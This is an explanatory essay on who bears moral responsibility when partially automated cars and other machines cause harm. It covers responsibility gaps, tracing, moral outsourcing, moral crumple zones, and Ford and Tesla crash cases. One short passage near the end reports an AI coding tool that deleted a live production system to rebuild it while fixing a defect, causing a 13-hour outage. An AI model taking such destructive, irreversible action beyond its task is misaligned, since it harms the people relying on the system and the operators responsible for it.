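The NTSB determines causes and leaves others to assign blame. Philosophers have argued since at least 2004 about who deserves blame for what machines do, and some think that nobody is to blame for certain harms. Their first examples were Mars rovers, elevators and weapons. A car with a driver watching it is different, so it isn't obvious that their argument applies.

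### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The operating manual sets the boundary, because by describing exactly what the machine will do in normal use, the manufacturer hands control of it to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally explode.

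Sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm a supervised machine causes. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. When the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, and uses pictures of the ground it has crossed to learn which terrain is easy. It falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after reaching Mars. Matthias thought such machines would become common, and that some of them have to make mistakes in order to learn. Society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a growing number of harms for which it could not justly hold anyone responsible.

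He did not expect human supervision to solve the problem, because people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. He also remarked that if every machine could have a human expert checking it, nobody would need the machine. Carmakers sell partial automation with roughly this arrangement, in which a driver supervises each car.

On his account of manuals, a manufacturer hands over control only of the behavior it describes. Ford's manual does not tell owners that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, so by this standard Ford remained responsible for that behavior. Ford's engineers also chose this rule themselves, rather than having it emerge from machine learning, and they could predict what the car would do.

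### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom a court should try if an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.

If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. If the aircraft learns from experience, it will make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer is easier to blame if the aircraft is merely inaccurate, like long-range artillery, because anyone who fires artillery accepts that some shells will go astray. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the more the officer would be punished for decisions that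 someone or something else made. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse.

Sparrow holds that war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

He was writing about machines far more independent than a car with lane centering, and he accepted that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he thought a version of the problem would remain whenever that person relied on a computer for the facts. His example is a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft as icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe. A supervising driver is better off than this pilot, because the driver can see the road through the windshield. The officer's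 predicament applies more directly to the driver. Holding the driver responsible ensures that somebody answers for a death, but it risks punishing a person for something they could not control.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are at least four separate problems. Their example of a gap in culpability is a road crash. The table applies all four definitions to driving.

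| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A driver, a carmaker and two software suppliers together bring about an avoidable crash that none of them could have predicted or prevented alone |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | A car brakes hard on an empty road, and neither the driver nor the engineers can tell an injured passenger why |
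| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions | A regulator leaves a system on the road but can't tell the public how often it crashes per mile, because nobody reports the miles |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A manager makes the steering smoother and thinks that keeping drivers attentive is another department's job |

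(Some researchers use "culpability gap" for something else, the difference between the blame a driver receives and the blame that the driver's actual ability to act would justify.)

These gaps can occur separately. After the San Antonio crash, Ford could explain why the cruise control hadn't slowed for the Honda, but that didn't settle who deserved blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give practical reasons to care about culpability. People who can always escape blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat and could easily settle on the driver.

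Some argue that responsibility gaps can arise without machine learning, because companies and bureaucracies have long produced them through "the problem of many hands." Suppose one team at a carmaker decides when the camera gives a warning, another decides which obstacles the cruise control ignores, and a third writes the manual. Each team's choice is defensible, but together they let a distracted driver approach a stopped car at 75 mph, which no one decided to allow.

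*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, distinguishes responsibility gaps from the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible for a harm but it is hard to work out how responsible each one is. Its example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes.

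That seems right about the ferry, where people plainly neglected their jobs. The case of the carmaker's three teams is harder, because each team did its own job reasonably well. But somebody should have been checking how the pieces worked together. If that person did the job badly, they are to blame, and if nobody had the job, whoever organized the work is. When many people contribute to a harm, blame is more often hard to assign than absent.

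### The argument for partly automated cars

Applied to partial automation, the argument for a responsibility gap goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. Supervising a car for a long time removes the driver's ability to act in time.
3. The maker did not control the car at the moment it failed.
4. The machine is not a moral agent.
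5. So no one is fully to blame.

Even if the argument shows that no one is *fully* to blame, the driver and several people at the carmaker might each be partly to blame. Blame also isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide. If two people leave a gate open because each expects the other to close it, each may deserve as much blame as one careless person would have. The argument also omits regulators, who decide what carmakers may sell.

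Hardly anyone in this debate thinks today's cars are moral agents. The Cambridge chapter points out that blame makes sense only for something it can affect, and that even this isn't enough, since dogs feel pain but nobody holds them responsible for knocking over a vase. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grants that a car can pursue a goal, follow rules and defer to a supervisor, much as a small child can. But it can't discuss the reasons for what it did or accept criticism. The other premises are more doubtful.

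### Does blame require control at the time?

If a man with epilepsy has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist, he has no control over the car when it hits her. According to the Cambridge chapter, most people would still hold him responsible, because he knew he might have a seizure, was able to weigh that risk, and chose to drive. Nyholm similarly argues that anyone who chooses to run a dangerous machine that behaves at random can be responsible for the results, even though nobody can predict or control what it will do.

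These cases show that earlier control can be enough. The chapter applies this to self-driving cars, whose users don't know when an accident will happen but know, or should know, that the car could hit a cyclist. It concludes that someone who uses the car anyway is responsible for such an accident. It allows for a responsibility gap only where the consequences are unforeseeable or another condition for responsibility is missing.

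At least for blame, this argument covers too many cases. Everyone who drives an ordinary car knows that it could hit a cyclist. If a careful driver hits one who swerves out from behind a van, most people would think the driver unlucky rather than blameworthy. The man with epilepsy is different because the risk he took was unusually high and he had no good reason to impose it on others. He would deserve much less blame if his doctor had assured him that his seizures were under control. To blame someone for an earlier choice, we have to show that the choice itself was wrong given what the person knew.

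### The tracing objection

A drunk driver may be physically unable to brake in time, but we still blame them because they chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call it tracing when we hold a person responsible for what followed from an earlier choice they controlled. The tracing objection to the responsibility gap is that a supervising driver also made such a choice by switching the system on and relying on it, and so is to blame for any later lapse of attention.

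The Philadelphia crash is easy to trace to earlier choices, because the driver had been drinking. It is much harder to say what the San Antonio driver should have done differently at the start of his trip. He switched on Ford's BlueCruise on a highway where the system allows it. That was legal, and it was one of the reasons he had bought the car.

People choose to drink, and nearly everyone knows what alcohol does, but attention fades without anyone choosing it. Drivers may not know this will happen, and the Macquarie simulator experiment suggests they may not even notice when it does. Someone who plans to drink can also arrange a ride home, while the only similar precaution for someone supervising a car is to leave the system off.

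The size of the risk matters too. Driving drunk greatly increases the chance of a crash, while existing crash data don't show that switching on partial automation increases it. If drivers deserve blame only in proportion to the risk they knowingly took, simply using the system adds little or nothing to their blame.

Experience makes the objection stronger. A driver who has noticed several times that they barely remember the last ten miles knows something similar to what the man with epilepsy knew. Warnings from the car are also evidence, and the San Antonio driver had received two in the half minute before the crash. However, a warning is weaker evidence if it often appears when the driver's hand is already on the wheel, as in the month-long Tesla trial.

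Even without tracing, the premise that supervision *removes* the ability to act is too strong. In the vigilance experiments, people still caught more than half of the signals after their attention had declined. A driver who would notice three out of four stopped cars is able to notice them, even if she misses one. Some drivers also start looking away as soon as the car begins to steer, before monotony could have reduced their attention. The premise is most convincing when the car leaves no time to react, as in Ana's swerve, but then it doesn't matter how long she had been supervising.

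### Reading the news and daydreaming

Suppose Ben and Carla are supervising identical cars on the same highway. Ben is reading the news on his phone. Carla is looking straight ahead and thinking about her sister's wedding. Each fails to notice a stopped car and hits it at the same speed.

Ben picked up the phone knowing he wasn't supposed to, and he could have put it down at any moment. He had control and knowledge while he was doing wrong, so blaming him doesn't require tracing the crash back to an earlier choice. If months of trouble-free driving had convinced him that the car could handle anything, he underestimated the danger, which makes him less reckless. But he still ignored a clear instruction he could easily have followed.

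Carla never decided to stop watching. People can stop daydreaming once they notice it, but they often don't notice for a while, and trying to stay attentive doesn't reliably prevent it. If she deserves serious blame, it is probably for something earlier, such as setting out exhausted or leaving the system on after catching herself drifting twice.

People blame drivers who daydream while steering by hand, but Carla may deserve less blame than they do, because steering keeps bringing a driver's attention back to the road. Casner and Schooler's pilots likewise reported far fewer unrelated thoughts when they were adjusting the automation. If driving is similar, the carmaker designed a situation that made Carla much more likely to daydream. She is still partly responsible for being in it, since she could have driven the car herself.

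Many drivers fall somewhere between Ben and Carla. The San Antonio driver chose to look at the navigation screen, but he probably never decided to spend most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at it. That makes him more blameworthy than Carla but less blameworthy than Ben.

### What the maker could foresee

Carmakers don't control a customer's car when it fails, but tracing applies to them even more strongly than to the driver. Ford made its design choices in advance, with time to think and experts to consult. Bainbridge had described the problem of monitoring automation in 1983, the Williston crash happened in 2016, and Ford's documents from 2018 and 2019 recorded drivers who stopped paying attention. Ford also knew about the 65 mph rule. The premise about the moment of failure leaves out that Ford could both foresee this kind of crash and do something about it beforehand.

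Ford's best defense is that it told drivers to watch the road. Sparrow thinks that manufacturers who disclose a weapon's limitations can pass responsibility to the people who use it anyway. An officer can choose not to use a weapon that is known to misidentify targets, just as a driver can leave BlueCruise off. But accepting the duty to watch the road doesn't guarantee that a driver can do so constantly. Ford can't rely on disclosure for the 65 mph rule, because it left that rule out of the manual.

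Knowing the statistical risk of a harm is often enough for blame, so a carmaker can be to blame even if it foresaw inattention only in general, without knowing which driver would crash or where. Matthias argues that a statistic about how well elevators usually perform is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help in assigning responsibility. But if a company knows that one in ten thousand of its ladders will snap, it can be to blame for selling them if it could have made safer ones at a reasonable cost, even though it can't name the customers who will fall.

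That condition matters because the makers of ordinary cars can foresee that some customers will drive drunk, yet they don't deserve blame for every such crash. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that there are no responsibility gaps, because when an autonomous machine causes harm, either nobody is to blame or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly responsible. On this view, the important question is whether people built the machine to have a morally acceptable level of risk. Ford's easily reset distraction timer seems to fail this standard, because a better design was available.

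In other cases, the maker may have done everything it reasonably could. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes how image-recognition software can give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian in one video frame, then in the next give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. To a person, the two frames would look the same. Engineers can reduce such errors through testing, but they can't anticipate every combination of light, road and object. The engineers in Ana's case were in this situation.

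Philosophers who see little new in the problem compare accidents involving supervised machines to the collapse of a well-built bridge. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that society can accept some blameless failures if it keeps the risk as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes a settled standard of reasonable care. Engineers have one for bridges, but nobody has settled one for software that learns.

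The argument therefore works only for a narrow group of crashes in which the driver lacked the time or awareness to react, careful engineers would have missed the danger, and the regulator had no reason to step in. Ana's crash belongs to this group, but the San Antonio crash doesn't, because both the driver and Ford had chances to prevent it. Matthias later put more emphasis on powerful people and companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap would mean confronting the big technology companies and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

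### Who is in charge of the car?

Google and Tesla responded differently to crashes in 2016, as Nyholm recounts. In February, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, and Google said, "We clearly bear some responsibility." In May, the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot died in the Williston crash, and Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible." Both companies promised to improve their technology.

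Nyholm thinks both answers can make sense. He argues that people worry about responsibility gaps because they imagine the machine acting alone, when it works with people who set its goals and supervise it. If an adult and a child rob a bank together on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun and does most of the work. In a case modeled on the Tesla, the driver is in the adult's position. In a case modeled on Google's car, the engineers who monitor and update the car are the main people responsible.

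However, Nyholm describes the Tesla-type driver as someone who supervises the car and would take over if necessary. This assumes that supervision works, which the studies of drivers give reason to doubt. An adult who directs a child in a robbery also understands what the child is doing, whereas a driver may not know about the 65 mph rule.

Nyholm more usefully proposes some questions for deciding which people are most responsible. Who is supervising the car? Who can start, stop or take over from it? Whose preferences does its driving style follow? Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road? Who understands, at least in general terms, how it works? In the San Antonio crash, the driver was supervising the car and could have stopped it. Ford decided how it would treat stationary vehicles and understood how it worked. The driver had the better view of that particular road, but Ford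 could learn from many cars. These answers suggest that the driver and Ford share responsibility, though Nyholm doesn't claim to know how to divide it.

### Making amends without blame

In cases like Ana's, people may owe the victims something even if they don't deserve blame. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) argues that designers must take responsibility for the systems they make, even though they aren't blameworthy for the harm those systems may cause. This is a form of vicarious responsibility, which is responsibility for what someone or something else has done. Parents whose toddler breaks a neighbor's window apologize and pay for it, even if they were watching the child properly. Similarly, the engineers in Ana's case would owe the motorcyclist's family an honest explanation and an effort to prevent it from happening again. This would help with a gap in accountability, but the family would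 still have no one to blame. It would also be a poor substitute for blame in the variant where the manager knew about the swerve.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin discuss fully autonomous cars in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014). In Nyholm's summary, they say that holding manufacturers responsible could discourage them from developing a technology that might save lives. They also think it would be unfair to expect users to stay alert enough to prevent such rare accidents. Blaming only the users whose cars hit someone would punish bad luck, since every user takes the same risk. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. As an invented example, if a million cars cause ten such deaths a year and each family receives $5 million, each owner would pay $50 a year.

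The point about rare accidents applies directly to partial automation, because carmakers require exactly the kind of attention that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it would be unfair to expect. Their point about luck also applies to drivers like Carla who are no more careless than everyone else. It applies less well to Ben, who takes a bigger risk than most users. Their argument for sparing manufacturers is about the effects of holding them responsible, so it doesn't show that a manufacturer that ignored a known danger is innocent. Making only the owners pay could also give carmakers less reason to improve their systems, unless insurers charged more for the worse ones.

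### Would a gap be so bad?

An insurance payment might not satisfy victims' families. John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, described a "retribution gap" in 2016, in which people strongly want to punish someone but nobody deserves punishment. He worried that people would lose trust in the law if it couldn't respond to this desire.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, thinks society should resist the desire for retribution rather than try to satisfy it. She accepts that AI produces responsibility gaps, but argues that people overestimate what blame and punishment achieve and can pursue justice without either. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), also doubts that the gaps are a serious problem. Gogoshin reports his point that a legal penalty can aim at preventing future harm rather than at retribution,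 and may still satisfy the public. Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is any "techno-responsibility gap," his term for the supposed problem.

The Cambridge chapter argues that two purposes blame might serve can also be met in other ways. Engineers can prevent further harm by correcting the software, even if no one is a candidate for punishment, and a funeral can affirm the victim's worth. The first point is sound when engineers know what went wrong and want to fix it. But blame, or the threat of it, is one reason companies look for problems and spend money on fixing them. A funeral honors the person who died, but it doesn't tell the family why the car swerved, which they may want to know even more than they want someone punished.

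Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option seriously wrongs someone, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare the doctor the guilt of making it. A supervising driver doesn't get this relief, because the carmaker leaves the driver in charge of any emergency the car can't handle.

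## Does calling a machine autonomous excuse the people behind it?

Leaving a choice to a machine can relieve someone of guilt only if the machine really makes the choice. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who led work on AI ethics at Accenture and Twitter, thinks people often make the decisions themselves and then blame the technology, which she calls moral outsourcing.

### Where the term comes from

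Chowdhury coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" in 2018. In a talk that year, she pointed out that nobody says "my racist toaster" or "my sexist laptop," yet people talk about AI this way and so avoid taking responsibility for what they build.

She defined moral outsourcing more strictly in Signal's *Human intelligence at the core* (2023), an interview for a business conference. By this definition, companies intentionally use language that makes AI seem alive so that they can shift responsibility for their decisions to "this alleged machine." She compared AI to a car that crashes into a wall, which is never the car's fault but "the fault of the person building it or driving it." Few people would disagree, but when the car is partly automated, it is hard to decide whether the builder or the driver is at fault.

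In a later interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Killing Free Will*, Chowdhury complained that when a company loses a database because of an AI tool, headlines say that an AI model erased it. If a server caught fire, she said, people would write that the product had failed, not that it had deleted the data. She holds AI companies partly responsible for this way of talking about AI, because they design their products to say things like "I think" and "I'm sorry."

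It is hard to prove that anyone talks this way to mislead. An engineer who says that the car "thought" a truck was a bridge may just be saving time. The term "moral outsourcing" is more useful if it covers anyone who places responsibility for a human choice on a machine, whatever their intent, though deliberate evasion is worse.

### Makers, users and onlookers

Companies can blame a product for what they built it to do or allowed it to do. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and awarded the customer C$812. Chowdhury's own example is engineers who said they didn't really know what their facial recognition software did, because it was making the decisions. She replied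 that people had programmed it to optimize for certain outcomes.

People who use a machine can also blame it for their own failures. *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines* (Malik, 2023) discusses a man named Reid, whom police wrongly jailed after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. Police accepted the match without question, told a court that a "credible source" had identified him, and refused to reconsider when he protested. Believing the match was automation bias. Saying afterwards that the software put Reid in jail would be moral outsourcing, because the police could have checked the match. A driver who reads the news at the wheel and then says "the car did it" is also shifting responsibility to a machine.

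Onlookers also blame machines for people's decisions, often without gaining anything. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that people who treat AI as a moral agent forget that companies built it to serve their own interests. He points out that people don't traditionally call industrial machines "strong," though the machines lift far more than people can, but they routinely call software "intelligent" or say that it "hallucinates." On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, Chowdhury objected to the claim that AI causes layoffs, since executives decide whom to lay off. Journalists who repeat the claim may not mean to protect the executives, but they make it easier for the executives to avoid questions.

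### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Medsker and Virmani trace much of the confusion to the word "autonomous." Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In engineering, a machine is autonomous if it operates without a person's input at each step.
2. In ethics, following Kant, people are autonomous if they can govern themselves by principles they have thought about and accepted. This is part of what makes it fair to hold them responsible.
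3. Someone calls a machine autonomous because it fits the engineering definition.
4. The audience hears the ethical one, so "the system decided" seems to identify a culprit.
5. Nobody then asks who set the machine's goals, who gave it access to whatever it damaged, and who chose to release it.

A machine can meet the engineering definition of autonomy without meeting the ethical one. A dishwasher runs for an hour without input, but nobody thinks it governs itself by reasons. Medsker and Virmani want anyone who attributes harm to "autonomous behavior" in an incident report to specify the human decisions that made the behavior possible.

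SAE International advises against calling driving systems "autonomous", partly because the word suggests self-government, but even the most advanced systems follow their programming and their users' commands. A Level 2 feature barely fits the engineering definition either, since a person has to supervise it the whole time.

The fourth step is the weakest. People say that their car "doesn't want to start" without believing that it wants anything, and they may understand "the car decided not to brake" in the same way. Chowdhury offers examples of such language, as do Medsker and Virmani, but only experiments can show how often it changes whom people blame. Even if the word "autonomous" never misled anyone, "it was autonomous" would still be a bad excuse, because running without input doesn't make a machine responsible for anything.

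### Who decided not to brake for the Honda?

Ford had already decided that the car would not brake for the Honda in a situation like the San Antonio crash when it set the adaptive cruise control's 65 mph rule about stationary vehicles. It would have been natural to say afterward that BlueCruise made that decision, but this would have attributed Ford's choice to the system.

Describing the crash in terms of Ford's decisions, rather than saying "BlueCruise decided," raises the questions of why Ford allowed hands-free driving at speeds where the cruise control ignores stopped cars, and whether its customers knew about this. The owner's manual could easily have misled them. In it, Ford omits the 65 mph rule and states that automatic emergency braking works for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, though it warns that the system may struggle at night with vehicles that have no tail lights.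 Ford itself didn't expect the braking to work reliably at night and at highway speed. The NTSB called the manual's information "somewhat conflicting."

Identifying Ford's choice doesn't show that it was wrong, since braking suddenly for a bridge is dangerous too. When investigators asked about the rule, Ford said it had chosen the rule and explained why, rather than blaming the machine.

The NTSB was less clear about this in its statement of probable cause, which cited the "inability" of the partial automation system, including emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda. "Inability" is reasonable for the emergency braking, which had no such speed rule and still did not activate. But the cruise control can slow down for stationary cars at lower speeds, and Ford had programmed it not to at the speed this car was travelling. Anyone who read only this statement would think the technology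 had reached its limits, and would not learn that Ford had made a trade-off.

### When nobody chose what the machine did

The best objection to Chowdhury is that machines also do things nobody chose. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's software detected the stopped Elantra just before impact and gave it a confidence score of zero. No engineer chose that score for that car, and perhaps nobody could have predicted it. Matthias's responsibility gap does not depend on the word "autonomous". Someone could agree with Chowdhury that the Ford is not a moral agent, stop calling it autonomous, and still not know whom to blame for the score.

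Medsker and Virmani would reply that whatever a system seems to decide comes from goals and limits that people chose. This is true, but it doesn't prove that those people are to blame. If a healthy oak planted by a city falls on a parked car in a storm, the gardeners who chose it may have done nothing wrong. Medsker and Virmani also write that the actions of AI systems emerge "in ways that no individual actor fully controls," which concedes much of the objection. Chowdhury, too, allows that engineers may not have been able to rule out every bad decision, and this can happen even to careful engineers.

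However, people did make choices that affected what happened after the software produced the zero. Ford required a score of five before the car would brake, and it let drivers use BlueCruise at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Investigators can ask whether those choices were reasonable even if the zero was unforeseeable. Chowdhury's argument is effective against people who say "autonomous" to end an investigation. The investigation may still find no one to blame, as would happen in Ana's case.

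If people insist on finding a culprit anyway, they may well pick the driver, who is the easiest person to find.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation.

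Elish argues that automation spreads control among many people and machines, but the public and the law still tend to look for one individual in charge. The nearest human operator seems to fit because operators are officially responsible, were present, and had the last chance to act differently. The designers made their decisions years earlier, in groups, and few outsiders know their names. Blame can therefore fall on the operator even if nobody intended it.

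One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but it appeared closed on the control panel because the indicator light showed only whether the control system had signaled it to close. The operators misread the situation and took much of the blame. Another of her cases is Air France 447, but the concept fits that crew less well because most of the pilots in the later simulator experiment responded correctly to the first stall warning.

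Companies can create a moral crumple zone by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Medsker and Virmani argue that such a requirement often gives a company a legal defense without making anyone safer. They think that for oversight to be real, the system's design must give the person information about what the system is doing and why, enough time to evaluate it, and the authority to overrule the system. A supervising driver has this authority, but Ford didn't give its customers all the information they needed about stopped cars. The time available varies by crash. The San Antonio driver had about 12 seconds, and Ana had less than half a second.

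The San Antonio driver deserves some blame, so he is not a pure case of a moral crumple zone. He becomes one only if people blame him for more than he deserves, such as failing to compensate for a rule he couldn't have found in the manual. Ana would be a much clearer case if the carmaker blamed her for the swerve.

Medsker and Virmani add that operators also catch a system's mistakes, and the system then gets credit for being reliable. BlueCruise's billion hands-free miles probably include many trips on which a driver noticed trouble and took over. Nobody advertises the number of these takeovers, though the miles before each one still count toward the total.

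Their most recent example comes from software. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its AI coding tool, Kiro, to fix a defect. The tool deleted a live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to "user error," because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate. Medsker and Virmani say that the engineer took the blame for something no human could have prevented. This seems too strong, since somebody could have restricted the permissions, as they themselves recommend. In a way, Amazon did what Chowdhury asks of companies by naming a human decision instead of blaming the AI. But it left out its own decision to require two people to approve changes made by engineers but not changes made by the tool.

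Blaming a human can be just as evasive as blaming the machine. Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings* raises this concern about Microsoft, which cited "human error" after publishing a travel article that suggested visitors to Ottawa check out the local food bank. A company that cites "human error" has not explained which humans it means or what they could have done.

### Selling the car and blaming the driver

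Moral outsourcing shifts responsibility from people to the machine, while a moral crumple zone shifts it from the makers to the driver. A company can do both by emphasizing the machine's independence when it sells the car and the driver's control after a crash.

After the Williston crash in 2016, Tesla insisted that the customer was always in control. But that October, it released a promotional video of a Tesla driving through traffic. The video opened with the words "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons," followed by a statement that the car was driving itself.

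In Tesla's defense, the video promoted technology that owners did not yet have, and the company told them to supervise Autopilot. A company can also say without contradiction that its car does most of the driving and that the owner must watch it. But drivers who believe that the car drives itself will probably watch less closely, and Tesla assumed in its statement after the crash that they were watching all along. If a company encouraged drivers to trust the car too much, it can't fairly blame that trust entirely on them.

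Promoting a car as self-driving isn't yet moral outsourcing, because no harm has happened for anyone to answer for. But people who have learned to think of the car as the driver may blame it first when something goes wrong, and blame its maker only later, if at all.

### What names and commercials promise

The name "Autopilot" is more accurate than it sounds, since pilots have to monitor an airplane's autopilot too, but most car buyers aren't pilots. In 2019, Eric Teoh of IIHS asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe with five partial automation systems, giving them only the systems' names. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any of the others, which had names like Super Cruise and Traffic Jam Assist. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

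The drivers were judging names, so differences in how well the systems work can't explain the results. But some of them had presumably heard of Tesla's system and were responding to its reputation as well as the word. The survey also measured what people believed about the systems rather than how those people drive.

Ford chose a vaguer name, but its advertising has drawn criticism. The Associated Press reported that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, showed one of Ford's commercials at the agency's March 2026 hearing on the two Ford crashes. In it, a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to the children in the back. Homendy said that carmakers were marketing these systems as safety improvements that let drivers focus on something else. Ford and other carmakers emphasize that drivers must be ready to take control at any time.

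Fortune's *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (2026) reported that the board's concerns extended to the whole industry. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy said manufacturers often tell her that automation will solve the problem of road deaths. She warned that they "need to be very careful with these claims." She contrasted partial automation with automatic emergency braking, which has much better evidence behind it. She said rear-end crashes fell by half in vehicles with both emergency braking and forward collision warning. She doesn't use the lane-centering feature in her own Subaru because "I will get distracted."

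In the commercial the mother closes her eyes, although Ford tells owners in the manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times. The commercial was playful, and nobody has shown that either driver in the two crashes had seen it. The NTSB also believed that the San Antonio driver understood the system's limitations. But more people watch commercials than read manuals, and Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chairman, complained that some of these systems have trouble with stationary vehicles and that carmakers disclose this only in the manual, which many people don't read all the way through.

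In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would avoid the suspension. Tesla had objected that no customer had complained. This is weak evidence that the name was harmless, because customers who overestimate what a car can do have no reason to complain until it fails.

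A more modest name probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Volvo called its system Pilot Assist, and several drivers in the month-long trial still paid less attention as they got used to it. A better name can correct what buyers believe at first, but months of driving without problems will also shape their beliefs.

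## Do people hand over moral judgement along with the task?

Drivers who think the car is driving may also stop making some of the decisions that affect other people on the road. Driving involves many such decisions, though few drivers think of them as moral. Someone who drives 20 miles at 80 mph instead of 70 arrives about two minutes sooner, but would hit a stopped car with about 30% more energy. The driver saves two minutes, but other people bear much of the risk, as they do when someone follows too closely or drives home exhausted.

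Partial automation carries out some of these decisions, but it makes fewer of them than it seems to.

| Decision | Who makes it when the automation is on |
|---|---|
| How fast to go | The driver sets a speed within the carmaker's limits, and the car holds it or slows for traffic |
| How much room to leave | The driver picks one of the distances the carmaker offers, and the car keeps it |
| Whether to let someone merge | The driver, since the car usually reacts only once the other car is in front |
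| How readily to brake for something that may not be there | The carmaker, in advance |
| Whether to stop for a stranded motorist | The driver |
| Whether the driver is fit to drive | The driver |

Drivers who control the speed themselves adjust it all the time, for example when they see someone changing a tire on the shoulder. With the automation on, they choose a speed once, and the setting stays until they change it. They hand over moral judgement as well as work if, because the car is holding 75 mph without trouble, they stop asking whether that is too fast for the rain.

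Carmakers can also remove some choices. A Swedish transport authority has recommended voting against a Europe-wide rollout of Tesla's supervised driving software unless the company disables the software's ability to exceed speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). If Tesla agreed, its customers would no longer decide whether to let the software speed, though they would still have to decide when the legal limit is too fast.

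### Do supervising drivers feel responsible?

Most drivers in one small study still felt responsible when using partial automation. *Who's in charge?* (Erhardsson and Lidander, 2020), a master's thesis written in collaboration with Volvo, reanalyzed a study in which 19 people in California drove with one system resembling Level 2 and another resembling Level 4. Of the 17 who commented on who was responsible at Level 2, 13 felt that they were, two felt somewhat responsible, and two thought the system was. Those who felt responsible said that they could still steer and brake, and that they had turned the system on. Those who didn't said, for example, that the car seemed to steer well enough without help.

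At Level 4, where the system does all the driving, 10 of 18 people still felt responsible. Only two people gave the official answer for both Level 2 and Level 4. Many people seem to assume that whoever sits in the driver's seat is responsible, whatever the system does. People who assume this can give the right answer at Level 2 without necessarily understanding what the system requires of them.

The students also interviewed ten regular users of Level 2 systems, who felt almost as responsible with the system on as when driving manually. When they rated particular duties, they felt strongly responsible for keeping people safe, but much less so for obeying laws such as speed limits, because they thought the system partly handled that. This is a small sign of handing over judgement, since the driver chooses the speed the car holds, even when it is illegal. Some treated the car's instructions,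 such as to keep their hands on the wheel, as advice they could dismiss because they were the ones responsible. One who trusted the system completely said that if it failed to brake as expected, "I think I would blame the car actually."

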